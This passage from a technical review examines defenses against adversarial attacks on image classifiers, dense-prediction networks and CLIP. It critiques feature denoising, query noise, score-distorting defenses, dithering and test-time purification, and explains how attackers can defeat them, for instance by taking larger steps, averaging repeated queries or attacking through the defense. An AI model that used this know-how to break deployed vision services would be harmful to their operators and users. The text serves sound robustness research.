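Most of the accuracy here comes from adversarial training, as in the white-box tests. The four Gaussian blocks add 3.3 points, but 1.0 of those points comes from the blocks even without a filter.

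In these tests, the local filters do no better than a block with no filter. They beat the filterless block in the white-box ablation, which was the best evidence that the blocks work by removing noise. Here only the filters that connect distant parts of the image help, so the benefit may come from those connections. The last row has no matching control with filterless blocks throughout the network, so some of its 6.4-point gain could come from the many extra layers.

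For the 2018 contest, Xie and colleagues put non-local blocks throughout a larger network, ResNeXt-101. It scored 50.6% against 48 unknown attackers, again with a budget of 32 levels. The runner-up scored 40.8%, and every other entry scored below 10%. The top two systems also differed in network and training, so the 3 to 6 points in the ablation are a better guide to what the blocks contribute than the ten-point lead.

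### How an attacker learns from queries

An attacker who can query the model doesn't need a substitute network. Many services return a score for each class, and the attacker can watch the margin f, the correct class's score minus the highest other score. The image becomes adversarial when f drops below zero. To find out which way to go, the attacker draws a random direction u, moves a small distance μ along it and compares two answers:

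g = [ (f(x + μu) − f(x)) / μ ] · u

The fraction estimates the slope of the margin along u. Averaged over many directions, g approximates the gradient, which the attacker can use in PGD. The natural evolution strategies (NES) attack works this way. Random-search attacks such as Square Attack only check whether a random change lowered the margin, and keep the change if it did.

Suppose a small random change to the current image lowers the margin from 0.600 to 0.598. The attacker keeps the change. If the defense adds fresh noise to every query, typically moving the margin by 0.01 in either direction, the attacker might instead measure 0.591 before the change and 0.604 after it. The margin seems to have risen, so the attacker discards a useful change. With these numbers, the sign of the difference is wrong about 44% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

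The attacker can send each query 50 times and average the answers, which reduces the error rate to about 16% but takes 100 queries instead of 2. Alternatively, the attacker can take a step ten times as large. If the margin changes in proportion, it then falls by 0.02, and the sign is wrong about 8% of the time, still with only 2 queries.

The defense has to draw new random noise for each query, because noise shared by both queries would mostly cancel in the subtraction. Test-time transformation ensembling and the published version of latent translation averaging use fixed sets of copies, so they don't offer this kind of protection.

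### Noise added to the picture

Byun, Go and Kim (2021) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* that adding a little noise to the picture neutralizes most query attacks and barely lowers clean accuracy. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021; not the Qin and colleagues who retested the denoising blocks) argue that this result overestimates the protection from small noise, because attackers can enlarge their steps. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the NES attack almost always succeeded when its step was as large as the defender's noise.

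Their defense adds Gaussian noise of size ν to each query. They derive an upper bound on the number of queries that grows in proportion to (ν/μ + 0.71)², where μ is the size of the attacker's step. Noise ten times as large as the step raises this bound about 230-fold compared with no noise. The bound gives a number of queries that is enough for the attack to make progress, but it doesn't prove that the attacker needs that many.

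Large noise also harms clean accuracy. One version of the defense therefore fine-tunes the network on noisy pictures first, which allows ν to rise from 0.02 to 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Qin, Fan and colleagues tested these defenses on ImageNet with up to 10,000 queries per picture and a budget of 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels. They tuned the attacker's step size and number of repeated queries. The table shows how often the attack failed:

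| Defense | Clean accuracy | NES | Bandit | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.90% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Denoising blocks | 54.20% | 67.9% | 42.6% | 24.2% |
| Adversarial training | 61.60% | 72.4% | 41.6% | 15.9% |
| Noise | 73.00% | 24.5% | 53.6% | 10.1% |
| Noise, with fine-tuning | 71.15% | 42.1% | 60.3% | 14.6% |
| Noise, with adversarial training | 58.15% | 86.4% | 81.0% | 38.6% |

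Bandit is a gradient-estimating attack that reuses what it learned in earlier steps. A sensible attacker would choose whichever attack works best against the defense. Across all seven attacks tested, the lowest attack failure rate was 24.0% for denoising blocks and 14.6% for noise with fine-tuning. Feature denoising therefore does better in the worst case, but it loses 17 points of clean accuracy. If the failure rates cover only pictures that the network classified correctly before the attack, as is usual, accuracy under the strongest attack is about 13% for denoising blocks and 10% for noise with fine-tuning.

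Adversarial training may explain much of the denoising network's result, since the plain adversarially trained network does better against NES and almost as well against Bandit. The best defense in the table combines adversarial training with noise. Adversarially trained networks tolerate noise well, so the defender can add more of it. Qin, Fan and colleagues didn't test noise together with denoising blocks.

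### Noise added to the features

Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, add the noise to chosen layers inside an already trained network. Their analysis links the attacker's chance of a wrong decision to this ratio:

(2ν/μ) · ‖∇_h L‖² / ‖∇_x L‖²

Here ν and μ are the variances of the defender's noise and the attacker's step, L is the margin, and the two gradients measure how sensitive the margin is to the features h and to the pixels x. Noise confuses an attacker most when it is added to a layer where the margin is very sensitive to the features. In a vision transformer (ViT) with a fixed amount of noise, accuracy under Square Attack was 77.3% with noise in the first layer and 48.3% with noise in the eleventh, where the gradient was about a third as large. The pattern was less regular in a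 VGG19, an older convolutional network.

Noise in a sensitive layer also causes more mistakes on clean pictures, so Nguyen and colleagues compared noise in the picture with noise in the features at the same loss of clean accuracy. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet pictures after 10,000 queries, with noise that lowers clean accuracy by about two points. Each cell shows the result for noise in the picture first, then for noise in the features.

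| Network | Square | NES | SignHunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39.8% / 41.5% | 41.5% / 40.6% | 47.2% / 49.3% |
| VGG19 | 17.8% / 22.2% | 11.5% / 28.4% | 27.1% / 32.8% |
| DeiT | 66.0% / 69.0% | 67.1% / 65.3% | 64.3% / 64.3% |
| ViT | 60.9% / 62.9% | 59.2% / 58.1% | 52.7% / 55.3% |

Without a defense, every network's accuracy fell below 8% under these attacks, so both kinds of noise help a great deal. Feature noise is clearly better only on the VGG19. On the other networks, the two differ by at most three points, and noise in the picture does slightly better against NES.

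The order reverses against SignFlip, an attack that uses only the predicted label. On CIFAR-10, a VGG19 with noise in the input image kept 86.0% accuracy under this attack, while one with noise in the features kept 76.5%. Their clean accuracy was nearly the same.

### Averaging repeated queries

Both groups also tested attackers who send each query several times and average the answers, the black-box form of expectation over transformation. Qin, Fan and colleagues conclude that this has a limited effect. Their bound still contains a term in ν⁴/μ² as the number of repeats goes to infinity. However, unlimited repeats average out the noise entirely and give the attacker the exact average output at each point, so the remaining term must come from a loose bound rather than a real limit on the attack.

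In their experiments, with the total fixed at 10,000 queries, averaging each query over ten repeats lowered Square Attack's failure rate on ImageNet from 35.3% to 17.1%. The failure rate for NES rose slightly, from 76.2% to 78.1%. NES already averages over many directions, so repeating queries mostly leaves it with fewer steps.

The results of Nguyen and colleagues for a VGG19 on CIFAR-10 give the clearest view, because the noise and the total of 10,000 queries stay the same:

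| Square Attack | Noise in the picture | Noise in the features |
|---|---|---|
| No repeats | 27.1% | 58.4% |
| Ten repeats of each query | 3.2% | 23.1% |

Averaging removes most of the protection in both cases, but feature noise keeps a clear lead. It also leads on a ResNet-50, with 21.1% against 13.3%. The tests against an attacker who averages used at most ten repeats and 10,000 queries.

### Misleading scores

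Newer defenses change only the scores that the service returns, not the picture or the features. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) divides the range of possible margins into intervals of length τ and reverses the order of the values within each one. If τ is 4, it reports a true margin of 7 as 5 and a true margin of 6 as 6, so the attacker sees the margin rise when it has fallen.

Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, point out that an attacker can look for increases instead. A later version of AAA mixes rising and falling stretches to prevent this. Fu, Guo and Luo attacked that version by switching direction whenever progress stopped, which lowered its accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5%. Their defense jumps between a rising and a falling line within each interval, so that neither direction is reliable. They report that it beats both AAA and random input noise on ImageNet, even under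 the strongest of their adaptive attacks. However, the intervals stay in order, so a change large enough to move the margin into a lower interval always lowers the reported margin. Larger steps might therefore help the attacker here too.

Two other recent proposals change the scores. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, reject random noise because attackers can average it away. Their defense computes scores whose apparent gradient points away from the true one, while keeping the top class and limiting the total change. They report state-of-the-art robustness with no loss of clean accuracy. AAA's history is a reason for caution, because an attacker who works out how a fixed distortion misleads can correct for it. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) instead multiplies the scores by a random factor for each query. An attacker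 who sees all the scores could cancel that factor by dividing one difference between scores by another, much as one of AutoAttack's losses does.

### Why these results don't carry over to white-box attacks

Defenses that change only the scores don't change the predicted class, so every adversarial example for the original network still works. An attacker with the weights can ignore the altered scores and run PGD as usual. An attacker who sees only labels can also get around these defenses. Under SignFlip, a label-only attack, a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 had 20.5% accuracy without a defense and 20.4% with AAA, which changes only the scores.

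Small random noise has nearly the same limitation. In their analysis, Nguyen and colleagues assume that the noisy network's average output equals the original network's output, and note that adversarial examples for the original then fool the noisy network too. The noise makes these examples harder to find by querying, but they still exist. An attacker could also build them on a substitute network and send each one only once. Qin, Fan and colleagues exclude such transfer attacks from their study, while the contests tested only these, so a good result in one kind of test is little evidence of a good result in the other.

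High contest scores did not guarantee white-box robustness. The guided denoiser and random resizing and padding each averaged more than 92% in the 2017 contest, but both later fell to 0% in white-box tests. The 2018 winner scored 40.4% under 100 steps of targeted PGD with changes of up to 16 brightness levels per pixel, slightly below the 41.7% of the plain ResNet-152 without denoising blocks.

A defense that fails against black-box attacks also fails against white-box attackers, because an attacker with full access to the model can use any black-box attack. The 2017 winner's 0.04% accuracy under five transferred attacks therefore rules out white-box robustness at a budget of 32 levels.

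## Tests on dense prediction and on frozen pretrained encoders

Most of the defenses so far protected classifiers, which assign one class to a whole picture. Dense prediction networks give an output for every pixel, such as the object it belongs to or its distance from the camera. Frozen encoders are large pretrained networks that turn a picture into features for many tasks without changing their weights.

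Both settings are hard for feature-level defenses that must be trained with the network. Channel-wise Activation Suppressing (CAS) and CIFS choose their multipliers by predicting the image's class, but a street scene contains many classes and depth estimation doesn't use classes at all. Feature Separation and Recalibration (FSR) needs class labels for training. Denoising blocks don't need classes, but they alter the features that later layers receive, so those layers have to adapt. With a frozen encoder, that could mean retraining every system that uses its features. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of PaliGemma, which answers questions about images. Its language model depends on features from a frozen image encoder, so changing the encoder could break the connection between the two.

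A transformation defense can leave the weights unchanged, but in dense prediction it must account for how the transformation moves pixels. Suppose four pixels in a row have distances of 10, 10, 50 and 50 meters. In a copy shifted one pixel to the right, the third pixel has a distance of 10 meters. Averaging the two outputs directly would give that pixel a distance of 30 meters, where there is no object. Shifting the copy's output back before averaging keeps the edge sharp. Mirroring, which gave test-time transformation ensembling (TTE) most of its gain, is harder to use with a pair of camera views, because mirroring both views reverses the direction in which objects shift from one to the other.

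### Stereo matching

A stereo network takes pictures from two side-by-side cameras and estimates the disparity, which is the number of pixels each point shifts between the two views. Closer objects have larger disparities. Lao and colleagues tested latent translation averaging on PSMNet, a stereo network, with driving scenes from the KITTI dataset. They averaged the aligned features of each picture separately, before the network compared the two.

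They knew of no established test-time defense for stereo, so they set up two baselines. One smooths the features, using a method adapted from the feature-level stochastic smoothing of Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2021). The other, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the outputs. For classifiers, randomized smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee. The table shows the mean disparity error in pixels under PGD at four budgets. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.005 is about 1.3 of the usual 255 steps.

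| Defense | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.83 | 63.97 | 131.66 | 161.70 |
| Feature smoothing | 7.28 | 63.86 | 131.46 | 161.79 |
| Randomized smoothing | 2.69 | 11.06 | 62.59 | 149.00 |
| Latent translation averaging, d = 2 | 3.76 | 17.98 | 44.77 | 77.59 |

Feature smoothing makes almost no difference. Lao and colleagues don't report how they adapted it or how strongly it smoothed, so this result is weak evidence against the original method. Randomized smoothing does best at the two smaller budgets and translation averaging at the two larger ones, perhaps because noise of a fixed strength can drown out a small perturbation but not a large one. The largest error reduction that Lao and colleagues claim for their method is 71.89%, in the 0.005 column, where randomized smoothing reduces the error by 83%.

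Neither method makes the distances reliable. If an object 10 meters away has a disparity of 40 pixels, an error of 18 pixels would lead the network to place it at 6.9 or 18.2 meters. With translation averaging at a budget of 0.005, about 71% of pixels still have an error of more than three pixels or 5%, compared with 85% without a defense.

The attacker seems to have ignored all three defenses. Lao and colleagues describe attacks on the pretrained PSMNet, and only for classification do they report attacks that use every shift. An attack on stereo that accounts for the defenses would need no new technique, since gradients pass through the shifts and the feature extractor. On CIFAR-10, such an attack removed about a third of the gain from averaging, even though that network was also adversarially trained.

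### Optical flow and segmentation

Optical flow is the movement of each pixel from one video frame to the next. RAFT, a neural network, estimates it by comparing the features of the two frames. Lao and colleagues used RAFT to test whether averaging features works better than averaging outputs. Both versions used the same shifts and aligned the results. Averaging features gave a lower error at every level of shifting.

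This is better evidence for averaging features than the CIFAR-10 comparison with TTE, where only linear steps followed the averaging and the order hardly mattered. Matching is nonlinear because the network must select one match. Suppose the correct match scores 1.0 in all three copies, and a false match 30 pixels away scores 1.6, 0.4 and 0.4. The network selects the false match only in the first copy, so averaging the three outputs gives an error of 10 pixels. If averaging the features first also averages the scores, the false match scores 0.8, which is below 1.0, so the error is zero. But if the false match had scored 2.4 in the first copy, its average would be 1.07, and the error would be 30 pixels.

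The attack took ten steps and changed only the first frame, by up to about ten brightness levels. Averaging recovered at most 29.2% of the lost accuracy. It recovered 7.5% of the accuracy lost to non-adversarial snow and 3.7% of that lost to non-adversarial rain.

In semantic segmentation, the network assigns a class to every pixel. The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, this is the number of pixels labeled with that class in both the prediction and the ground truth, divided by the number labeled with it in either, and the ratios are then averaged over the classes. Lao and colleagues ran two attacks, CosPGD and SegPGD, on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. The table gives mIoU in percent, first without a defense and then with shifts of up to three pixels as the defense.

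| Budget | CosPGD | SegPGD |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 18.40 → 32.75 | 1.02 → 23.46 |
| 4/255 | 17.16 → 27.38 | 0.47 → 9.06 |
| 8/255 | 15.39 → 22.41 | 0.40 → 2.30 |

Under SegPGD at 8/255, the defense nearly fails, even though Lao and colleagues describe no attack that accounts for the shifts. Such an attack could only lower these scores further. The alignment seems to work as intended. Near object boundaries, where misaligned averaging would do the most harm, the score under CosPGD at 4/255 rose from 13.74 to 23.28, almost as much as it did over the whole image.

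### Depth from a frozen encoder

Lao and colleagues used two frozen DINOv2 encoders, pretrained on unlabeled images, to estimate depth from a single image under ten steps of PGD at 8/255. They report that averaging undid 68.3% of the damage with the smaller encoder, but this figure uses a measure that gives large errors extra weight. By root-mean-square error, averaging undid 32.5% of the damage with the smaller encoder and 7.0% with the larger one.

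The attack was probably weak as well. It raised the smaller encoder's root-mean-square error from 0.396 to 0.645. Belousov and colleagues used 50 steps at 3/255 on another DINOv2 encoder and raised the error from 0.55 to 6.41. Their encoder was smaller, but size is unlikely to explain a tenfold higher error at less than half the perturbation budget.

### Dithering the input to DINOv2

Belousov and colleagues apply Floyd–Steinberg dithering to images before passing them to DINOv2. The algorithm rounds each color value to one of K levels and spreads the rounding error over neighboring pixels it hasn't processed yet. With three levels, the allowed values are 0, 127.5 and 255. A value of 100 becomes 127.5, which is 27.5 too bright, so the algorithm darkens the neighbors by a total of 27.5 before rounding them. An optional Gaussian blur then smooths the resulting dot pattern.

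They compared dithering with many other input transformations, using a perturbation budget of 3/255. Besides PGD, they used the structure invariant attack (SIA), which applies random resizing, flips, rotations or noise to blocks of several copies of the image and averages the gradients. SIA is close to expectation over transformation (EOT), except that its transformations don't have to match the defense. The table shows some of their results on the PascalVOC dataset, with segmentation in the last two columns.

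| Input transformation | Clean accuracy | PGD | SIA | Clean mIoU | SIA mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.89% | 0.00% | 0.39% | 79.26 | 21.26 |
| Mirror image | 94.76% | 31.45% | 1.18% | 79.07 | 23.38 |
| JPEG compression | 94.63% | 52.69% | 2.75% | 78.56 | 25.63 |
| Blur | 90.83% | 88.60% | 69.72% | 71.16 | 57.53 |
| Diffusion denoising, high noise | 80.60% | 79.42% | 79.42% | 61.30 | 61.51 |
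| Rounding to 3 levels | 85.85% | 80.08% | 65.66% | 64.08 | 51.96 |
| Dithering, 3 levels | 91.74% | 87.81% | 75.23% | 72.97 | 60.83 |
| Dithering, 3 levels, with blur | 90.83% | 88.99% | 79.55% | 72.12 | 64.58 |

SIA nearly eliminates the protection that mirroring and JPEG compression provide, although it targets neither. This fits Dziedzic and Krishnan's finding that an attacker doesn't need to know the exact defense.

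Passing on the rounding error helps, since dithering beats plain rounding to the same three levels in every column. But blur alone raises accuracy under SIA from 0.39% to 69.72%, and dithering adds only another ten points. Pérez and colleagues found that blur lowered robust accuracy, but their attacker knew about the blur. Blur also lowers the clean score more in segmentation (8.1 points) than in classification (4.1 points), probably because segmentation depends on exact edges.

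Belousov and colleagues also tested an informed attack, which reduced the picture to a fixed number of levels either at every step or half the time and used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for the rounding. The worst result for three-level dithering with blur was 77.33%, only 2.2 points lower than under ordinary SIA. Without blur, four-level dithering fell from 55.44% to 45.87%.

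They conclude that the defense holds up in the worst case, but the attack was too weak to show this. The description of the attack includes no blur step, although blur has exact gradients and the best defenses all use it. The attack also tried only 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 levels, so it never matched the defenses with two, four or five levels. When it did match, using three levels at every step, accuracy was 89.91%, higher than under ordinary SIA and almost as high as on clean pictures. When the attack always rounded, even the undefended model kept 91.61% accuracy, so the attack itself had failed. An attacker could instead average gradients over many slightly changed pictures, as Tramèr and colleagues did against k-winners-take-all.

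Blur might still offer some real protection at such a small budget. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that low-frequency attacks, which pass through a blur, needed a budget of about 16/255 to damage another encoder as much as high-frequency attacks did at 2/255. Running SIA through both the dithering and the blur would show how much of this protection remains.

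Larger encoders tolerate dithering better. In an image search task under SIA, three-level dithering without blur gave scores of 72.03% for the smallest DINOv2 encoder, 82.76% for the next size up and 88.85% for the largest, which scored 88.91% on clean images without a defense. The attacker did not account for the dithering in these tests.

### Test-time defenses for CLIP

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which give similar vectors for a picture and a matching caption. To classify a picture, it compares the picture's vector with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it works without training on those classes. In tests by Nie and colleagues, a PGD attack with a budget of only 1/255 reduced CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 63.9% to 0%.

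Several recent defenses leave CLIP's weights unchanged. One is test-time counterattacks (TTC), which Xing, Zhao and Sebe introduced in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025). TTC adds weak noise to an image and measures how far its features move. The features of attacked images move unusually little, which *Beyond False Stability* (2026) calls "false stability". TTC then changes such an image by up to 4/255 to push its features away from their current position.

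AOM, by Tong, Lai and colleagues (2025), corrects an image's features instead of the image itself and needs no training. According to *ReACT-CLIP* (2026), it averages the features of several noisy copies of the image and moves the original features in the direction this average indicates. It therefore uses random input changes to guide the correction.

Contrastive spectral rectification (CSR), the method of Nie and colleagues, starts by removing the picture's fine detail with a low-pass filter. If the features change a lot, it treats the picture as attacked. It then takes three gradient steps on the picture to increase

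sim(f(x + δ), f(x_low)) − λ · sim(f(x + δ), f(x))

f is the image encoder, x_low is the filtered picture, sim is cosine similarity, δ is the correction and λ is a weight. The first term pulls the features toward those of the filtered picture, and the second pushes them away from those of the attacked picture.

Lao and colleagues added latent translation averaging to TTC and CSR on ImageNet, using a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, and ten steps of PGD at 1/255:

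| Defense | Clean pictures | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| TTC | 49.34% | 38.49% |
| TTC with translation averaging | 54.92% | 48.10% |
| AOM | not reported | 44.06% |
| CSR | 58.65% | 18.76% |
| CSR with translation averaging | 59.43% | 31.08% |

Averaging helps both methods, on clean images as well as attacked ones. The table doesn't show that averaging beats AOM, because it compares AOM alone with two defenses combined and has no result for averaging alone. The score for CSR is also surprisingly low. On the same CLIP model, Nie and colleagues found that CSR beat TTC, 50.9% to 43.5%, averaged over ImageNet and five similar datasets. CSR seems to depend heavily on the setup, so its 12-point gain from averaging could be smaller when CSR works properly.

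Lao and colleagues also attacked a larger CLIP model to reduce the similarity between pictures and their captions. They report that averaging recovered up to 83.8% of the lost similarity, but that figure includes adversarial training, so it is an odd one to emphasize for a method that needs no training. Averaging alone recovered 62%, raising the similarity from −0.025 to 0.179, compared with 0.302 before the attack.

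### Attacks that ignore the CLIP defenses

Tests of these defenses usually compute the attack on CLIP alone and apply the defense afterwards. *ReACT-CLIP* states that its attack doesn't take the defense into account. Even in this setting, TTC does poorly against stronger attacks. At 4/255, Nie and colleagues measured TTC's average accuracy on the six general datasets at 14.7% under 50-step PGD and 0.6% under AutoAttack. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) also reports limited robustness for TTC under 100-step PGD.

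CSR did far better in the same tests, with 78.0% accuracy under PGD and 66.4% under AutoAttack. On some datasets, it was more accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones. For aircraft models at 1/255, accuracy was 22.7% on clean pictures and 31.2% under attack. This is probably because the attack uses the true label to push the picture away from its class, so a defense that pushes the picture back gains information about the label that a clean picture doesn't contain.

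Other results from Nie and colleagues support this explanation. On ImageNet at 4/255, CSR kept 60.3% accuracy under a PGD attack on the match between picture and text, but 49.7% under a PGD attack that used no label. An attacker who knew about CSR could avoid leaving such a hint, or use it to steer the correction toward a wrong class.

Even the comparison with adversarially trained models may involve attacks that weren't designed for them. In Nie and colleagues' tests, FARE, a version of CLIP with adversarial fine-tuning, fell only from 48.0% to 46.2% under PGD at 4/255. *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reports that FARE fell from 70.4% to 33.3% under AutoAttack at the same budget. The two studies may have used different versions of FARE, but the 1.8-point drop suggests that Nie and colleagues computed the attack on ordinary CLIP and reused the images for FARE.

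CSR changes only the input picture, so it can also protect other tasks. In segmentation with CLIP, it raised mIoU under PGD at 4/255 from 20.8 to 37.5, the same as its score on clean pictures, while TTC reached 21.9. Another defense, *ATAC* (2025), uses augmented copies of the picture to correct CLIP's output. *ATAC* claims only "nontrivial robustness" to adaptive attacks, although its average lead in the main tests was nearly 50%.

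### Purifying the features of a frozen encoder

Some feature-level defenses need no training. One is CLIPure, which corrects CLIP's image vector before comparing it with the captions, without changing the picture. In February 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported a result for CLIPure that would have been the strongest for any defense in this section. They argue that correcting the vector is easier than cleaning pixels because attacked and clean pictures differ more clearly in CLIP's features.

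One version, CLIPure-Cos, moves the image vector toward the vector of the text "a photo of a.", which names no class. The other, CLIPure-Diff, uses a diffusion model that has learned what CLIP's image vectors normally look like. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, CLIPure-Cos scored 72.6% on ImageNet, compared with 59.6% for the best adversarially trained network. It took 1.14 times as long to run as ordinary CLIP.

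A later appendix to the same paper withdraws these claims. Each correction step follows a gradient, so a gradient-based attack on the whole defense needs the gradient of that gradient. A software setting had prevented the program from storing the information needed to compute that second gradient, so AutoAttack received misleading gradients. In new tests at 8/255 with Square Attack, which needs no gradients, CLIPure-Cos scored 3.32% on CIFAR-10, down from the original 91.1%.

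Zhang and colleagues also worked out why CLIPure-Cos had seemed harmless on clean pictures. The gradient of cosine similarity is always perpendicular to the vector it changes. With very large steps, the vector swings back and forth, and after ten steps it points almost in its original direction. CLIPure-Cos therefore classifies pictures much as ordinary CLIP does, whether or not they have been attacked.

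CLIPure-Diff still averaged 59.9% accuracy over 13 datasets under Square Attack, so it may help against attackers who can only send queries, but its accuracy fell to 0.1% under BPDA. The same appendix still contains a table that gives it 94.6% under BPDA with EOT, presumably left over from the faulty tests.

The comparison under Square Attack also has a problem. Zhang and colleagues write that CLIPure-Diff beats adversarially trained versions of CLIP by a factor of more than 15. But the two versions they tested, FARE and TeCoA, have the same clean accuracy as each other on all 13 datasets, including 95.51% on CIFAR-10. Elsewhere in the paper, FARE and TeCoA have clean accuracies of 77.7% and 79.6% on CIFAR-10. The tests probably loaded the ordinary CLIP weights by mistake. If so, they compare CLIPure-Diff only with undefended CLIP.

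## Theory of filtering and averaging

CLIPure's results came from a faulty attack, and no test can rule out a better one. Among the methods covered so far, only randomized smoothing has a proof that can, as long as its assumptions hold. The arguments for filters and translation averaging explain why a defense should weaken a given perturbation, but they don't show that every perturbation within the budget will fail.

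### Why a fixed filter loses signal

A linear filter F acts on the picture and the perturbation in the same way:

F(x + δ) = F(x) + F(δ)

A linear filter that halves the fine detail in the perturbation δ also halves the fine detail in the image x, so it helps only to the extent that the attack uses frequencies that are not essential to the image.

Suppose a filter averages each pixel with its right-hand neighbor. A perturbation of +8, −8, +8, −8 averages to zero, but the filter also blurs the sharp edge in 100, 100, 140, 140 into 100, 120, 140. An attacker who knows about the filter can instead add 8 to every pixel. The filter leaves this perturbation unchanged and still blurs the edge.

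The attacker doesn't have to work this out by hand. A differentiable filter and the network behind it form one function, f(F(x)), and by the chain rule its gradient is

∇ₓL = Fᵀ∇L

where the ∇L on the right is the network's gradient at the filtered picture. Patterns that the filter removes have no slope, so PGD moves toward patterns that pass. This happened with the first-layer filter, where the perturbations moved to very low frequencies. A filter can still make attacks harder if the network was most sensitive to the frequencies it removes, but the attacker then faces a different network rather than a barrier.

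Lao and colleagues similarly argue that feature-level methods are inherently vulnerable to adaptive attacks because the filtering rules are fixed during inference. Their own method uses a fixed set of shifts, so the argument applies to it too.

### Removing part of a known perturbation

In *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020) separated a filter's effect on the perturbation from its effect on the picture. They assumed that the defender knows the perturbation exactly and can delete part of it without changing the picture, which no real defender could do. They attacked a ResNet-152, whose clean accuracy was 79%, on 10,000 ImageNet pictures, deleted part of each perturbation, and measured accuracy again.

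Deleting 80% of an FGSM perturbation with a budget of 8/255, at randomly chosen places in pixel space, raised accuracy only from 11% to 17%. The weighted sum from the first section may explain why, since deleting 800 of its 1,000 small changes still leaves a shift of 0.6, about six times the shift from random noise.

The frequency test used a wavelet transform to split the perturbation into one band of coarse structure and three of fine detail (horizontal, vertical and diagonal). The table shows accuracy under PGD after some of these bands were deleted.

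| Bands deleted from the perturbation | Budget 8/255 | Budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse structure | 2% | 18% |
| Any one detail band | 0% | 1–2% |
| Coarse structure and two detail bands | 70% | 72% |

The 70% accuracy in the last row is only nine points below clean accuracy, which is much better than the paper's abstract suggests. But a real filter couldn't achieve it, because removing those bands from the attacked picture would also remove nearly everything that makes it recognizable.

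The third test used the features of an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and reconstructs it. Under PGD, deleting 25% of the change in these features barely affected accuracy, while deleting 75% raised it to about 48%. This is limited evidence against denoising blocks, because those blocks clean the classifier's own features. Niu and colleagues found that the autoencoder's features showed little of the noise that Xie and colleagues had seen in classifiers, and they consider denoising feasible where the noise is visible.

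All three tests used perturbations made for the undefended network, so an attacker who knew which parts would survive could do more damage. But a learned denoiser doesn't have to remove parts at random, and the guided denoiser worked against attackers who didn't know about it even though it added pixel noise. The share of a perturbation that a defense removes is therefore a poor measure of how well the defense works.

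Niu and colleagues concluded that a defense should treat all frequency bands, and built a compression model that does so. They report 58.7% accuracy at 4/255 under an adaptive attack of 100 steps, almost the same as the 59.0% under an attack that did not account for the model. The adaptive attack was targeted, which makes it easier to resist. The model also uses a tanh function that pushes many of its internal values close to −1 or 1, where the function's slope is almost zero. Niu and colleagues count the attack's unusually small perturbations as a strength, but PGD normally moves every pixel by a full step, so the small perturbations may mean that the gradients had vanished.

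### How much averaging can reduce a perturbation

Translation averaging doesn't need to know which frequencies the attack uses, but it does need the shifted copies to respond differently. Let vᵢ be the change that the perturbation causes in the features of copy i, after alignment. Lao and colleagues approximate this change as linear in the perturbation. The average over N copies then has the mean squared size

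E‖(1/N) Σ vᵢ‖² = (1/N²) · ( Σ E‖vᵢ‖² + Σ_{i≠j} E⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ )

The first sum has N terms, one for each copy. The second has N(N − 1) cross terms, one for each ordered pair of different copies, which measure how closely the responses align. If the responses are uncorrelated, the cross terms vanish. If the responses also have equal size s, the right-hand side is s²/N, so the average has a root-mean-square size of s/√N. For 49 copies, this is one seventh the size of a single response.

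If the responses have a mean correlation of ρ instead, each cross term is ρs² on average, and the factor becomes

√( (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N )

As N grows, this approaches √ρ. For positive ρ it never falls below that value, however many copies the defender uses.

Lao and colleagues measured the correlations in a small vision transformer on ImageNet, under 100 steps of PGD with gradients through every shift. The mean correlation was 0.09 after the initial layer, between 0.21 and 0.41 in the transformer blocks, and 0.36 in the last block. Putting these values into the formula gives the following factors:

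| Responses | Mean correlation | 9 copies | 49 copies | Unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 0 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Initial layer | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Last block | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Most correlated block | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

In the last block, averaging 49 copies reduces the response by 39%, compared with 86% if the responses were uncorrelated. Averaging nine copies gives most of the 39% reduction.

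The 1/√N result requires the cross terms to add up to a small amount compared with the first sum. With 49 copies, there are 48 cross terms for every term in the first sum, so at a correlation of 0.36 they add up to about 17 times that sum. Lao and colleagues write that the measured values are far from perfect alignment and support their assumption of decorrelation, but they acknowledge that checking the condition would require measuring the total of the cross terms directly, which they haven't done.

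The calculation assumes that all responses are equally large and that the correlation is the same for 9 copies as for 49. Larger shifts probably give less similar responses, so extra copies could help more than the table indicates. The linear approximation may also be poor at larger budgets.

The factor also doesn't measure how much the defense weakens the best attack, because it compares the average with the individual responses to the same perturbation, and the attacker can choose a different perturbation once the defense is in place. Suppose there are two copies and two possible perturbations. One changes a feature by +3 in the first copy and −3 in the second, and the other changes it by +1 in both. An attacker who faces only the first copy chooses the first perturbation and gets a change of 3. Averaging the two copies cancels that change, so the attacker switches to the second perturbation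 and gets a change of 1. The responses are now perfectly correlated and the factor is 1, yet the defense has cut the change from 3 to 1. A defense can therefore be useful even if the responses are highly correlated under an adaptive attack, although the high correlation rules out 1/√N as the explanation.

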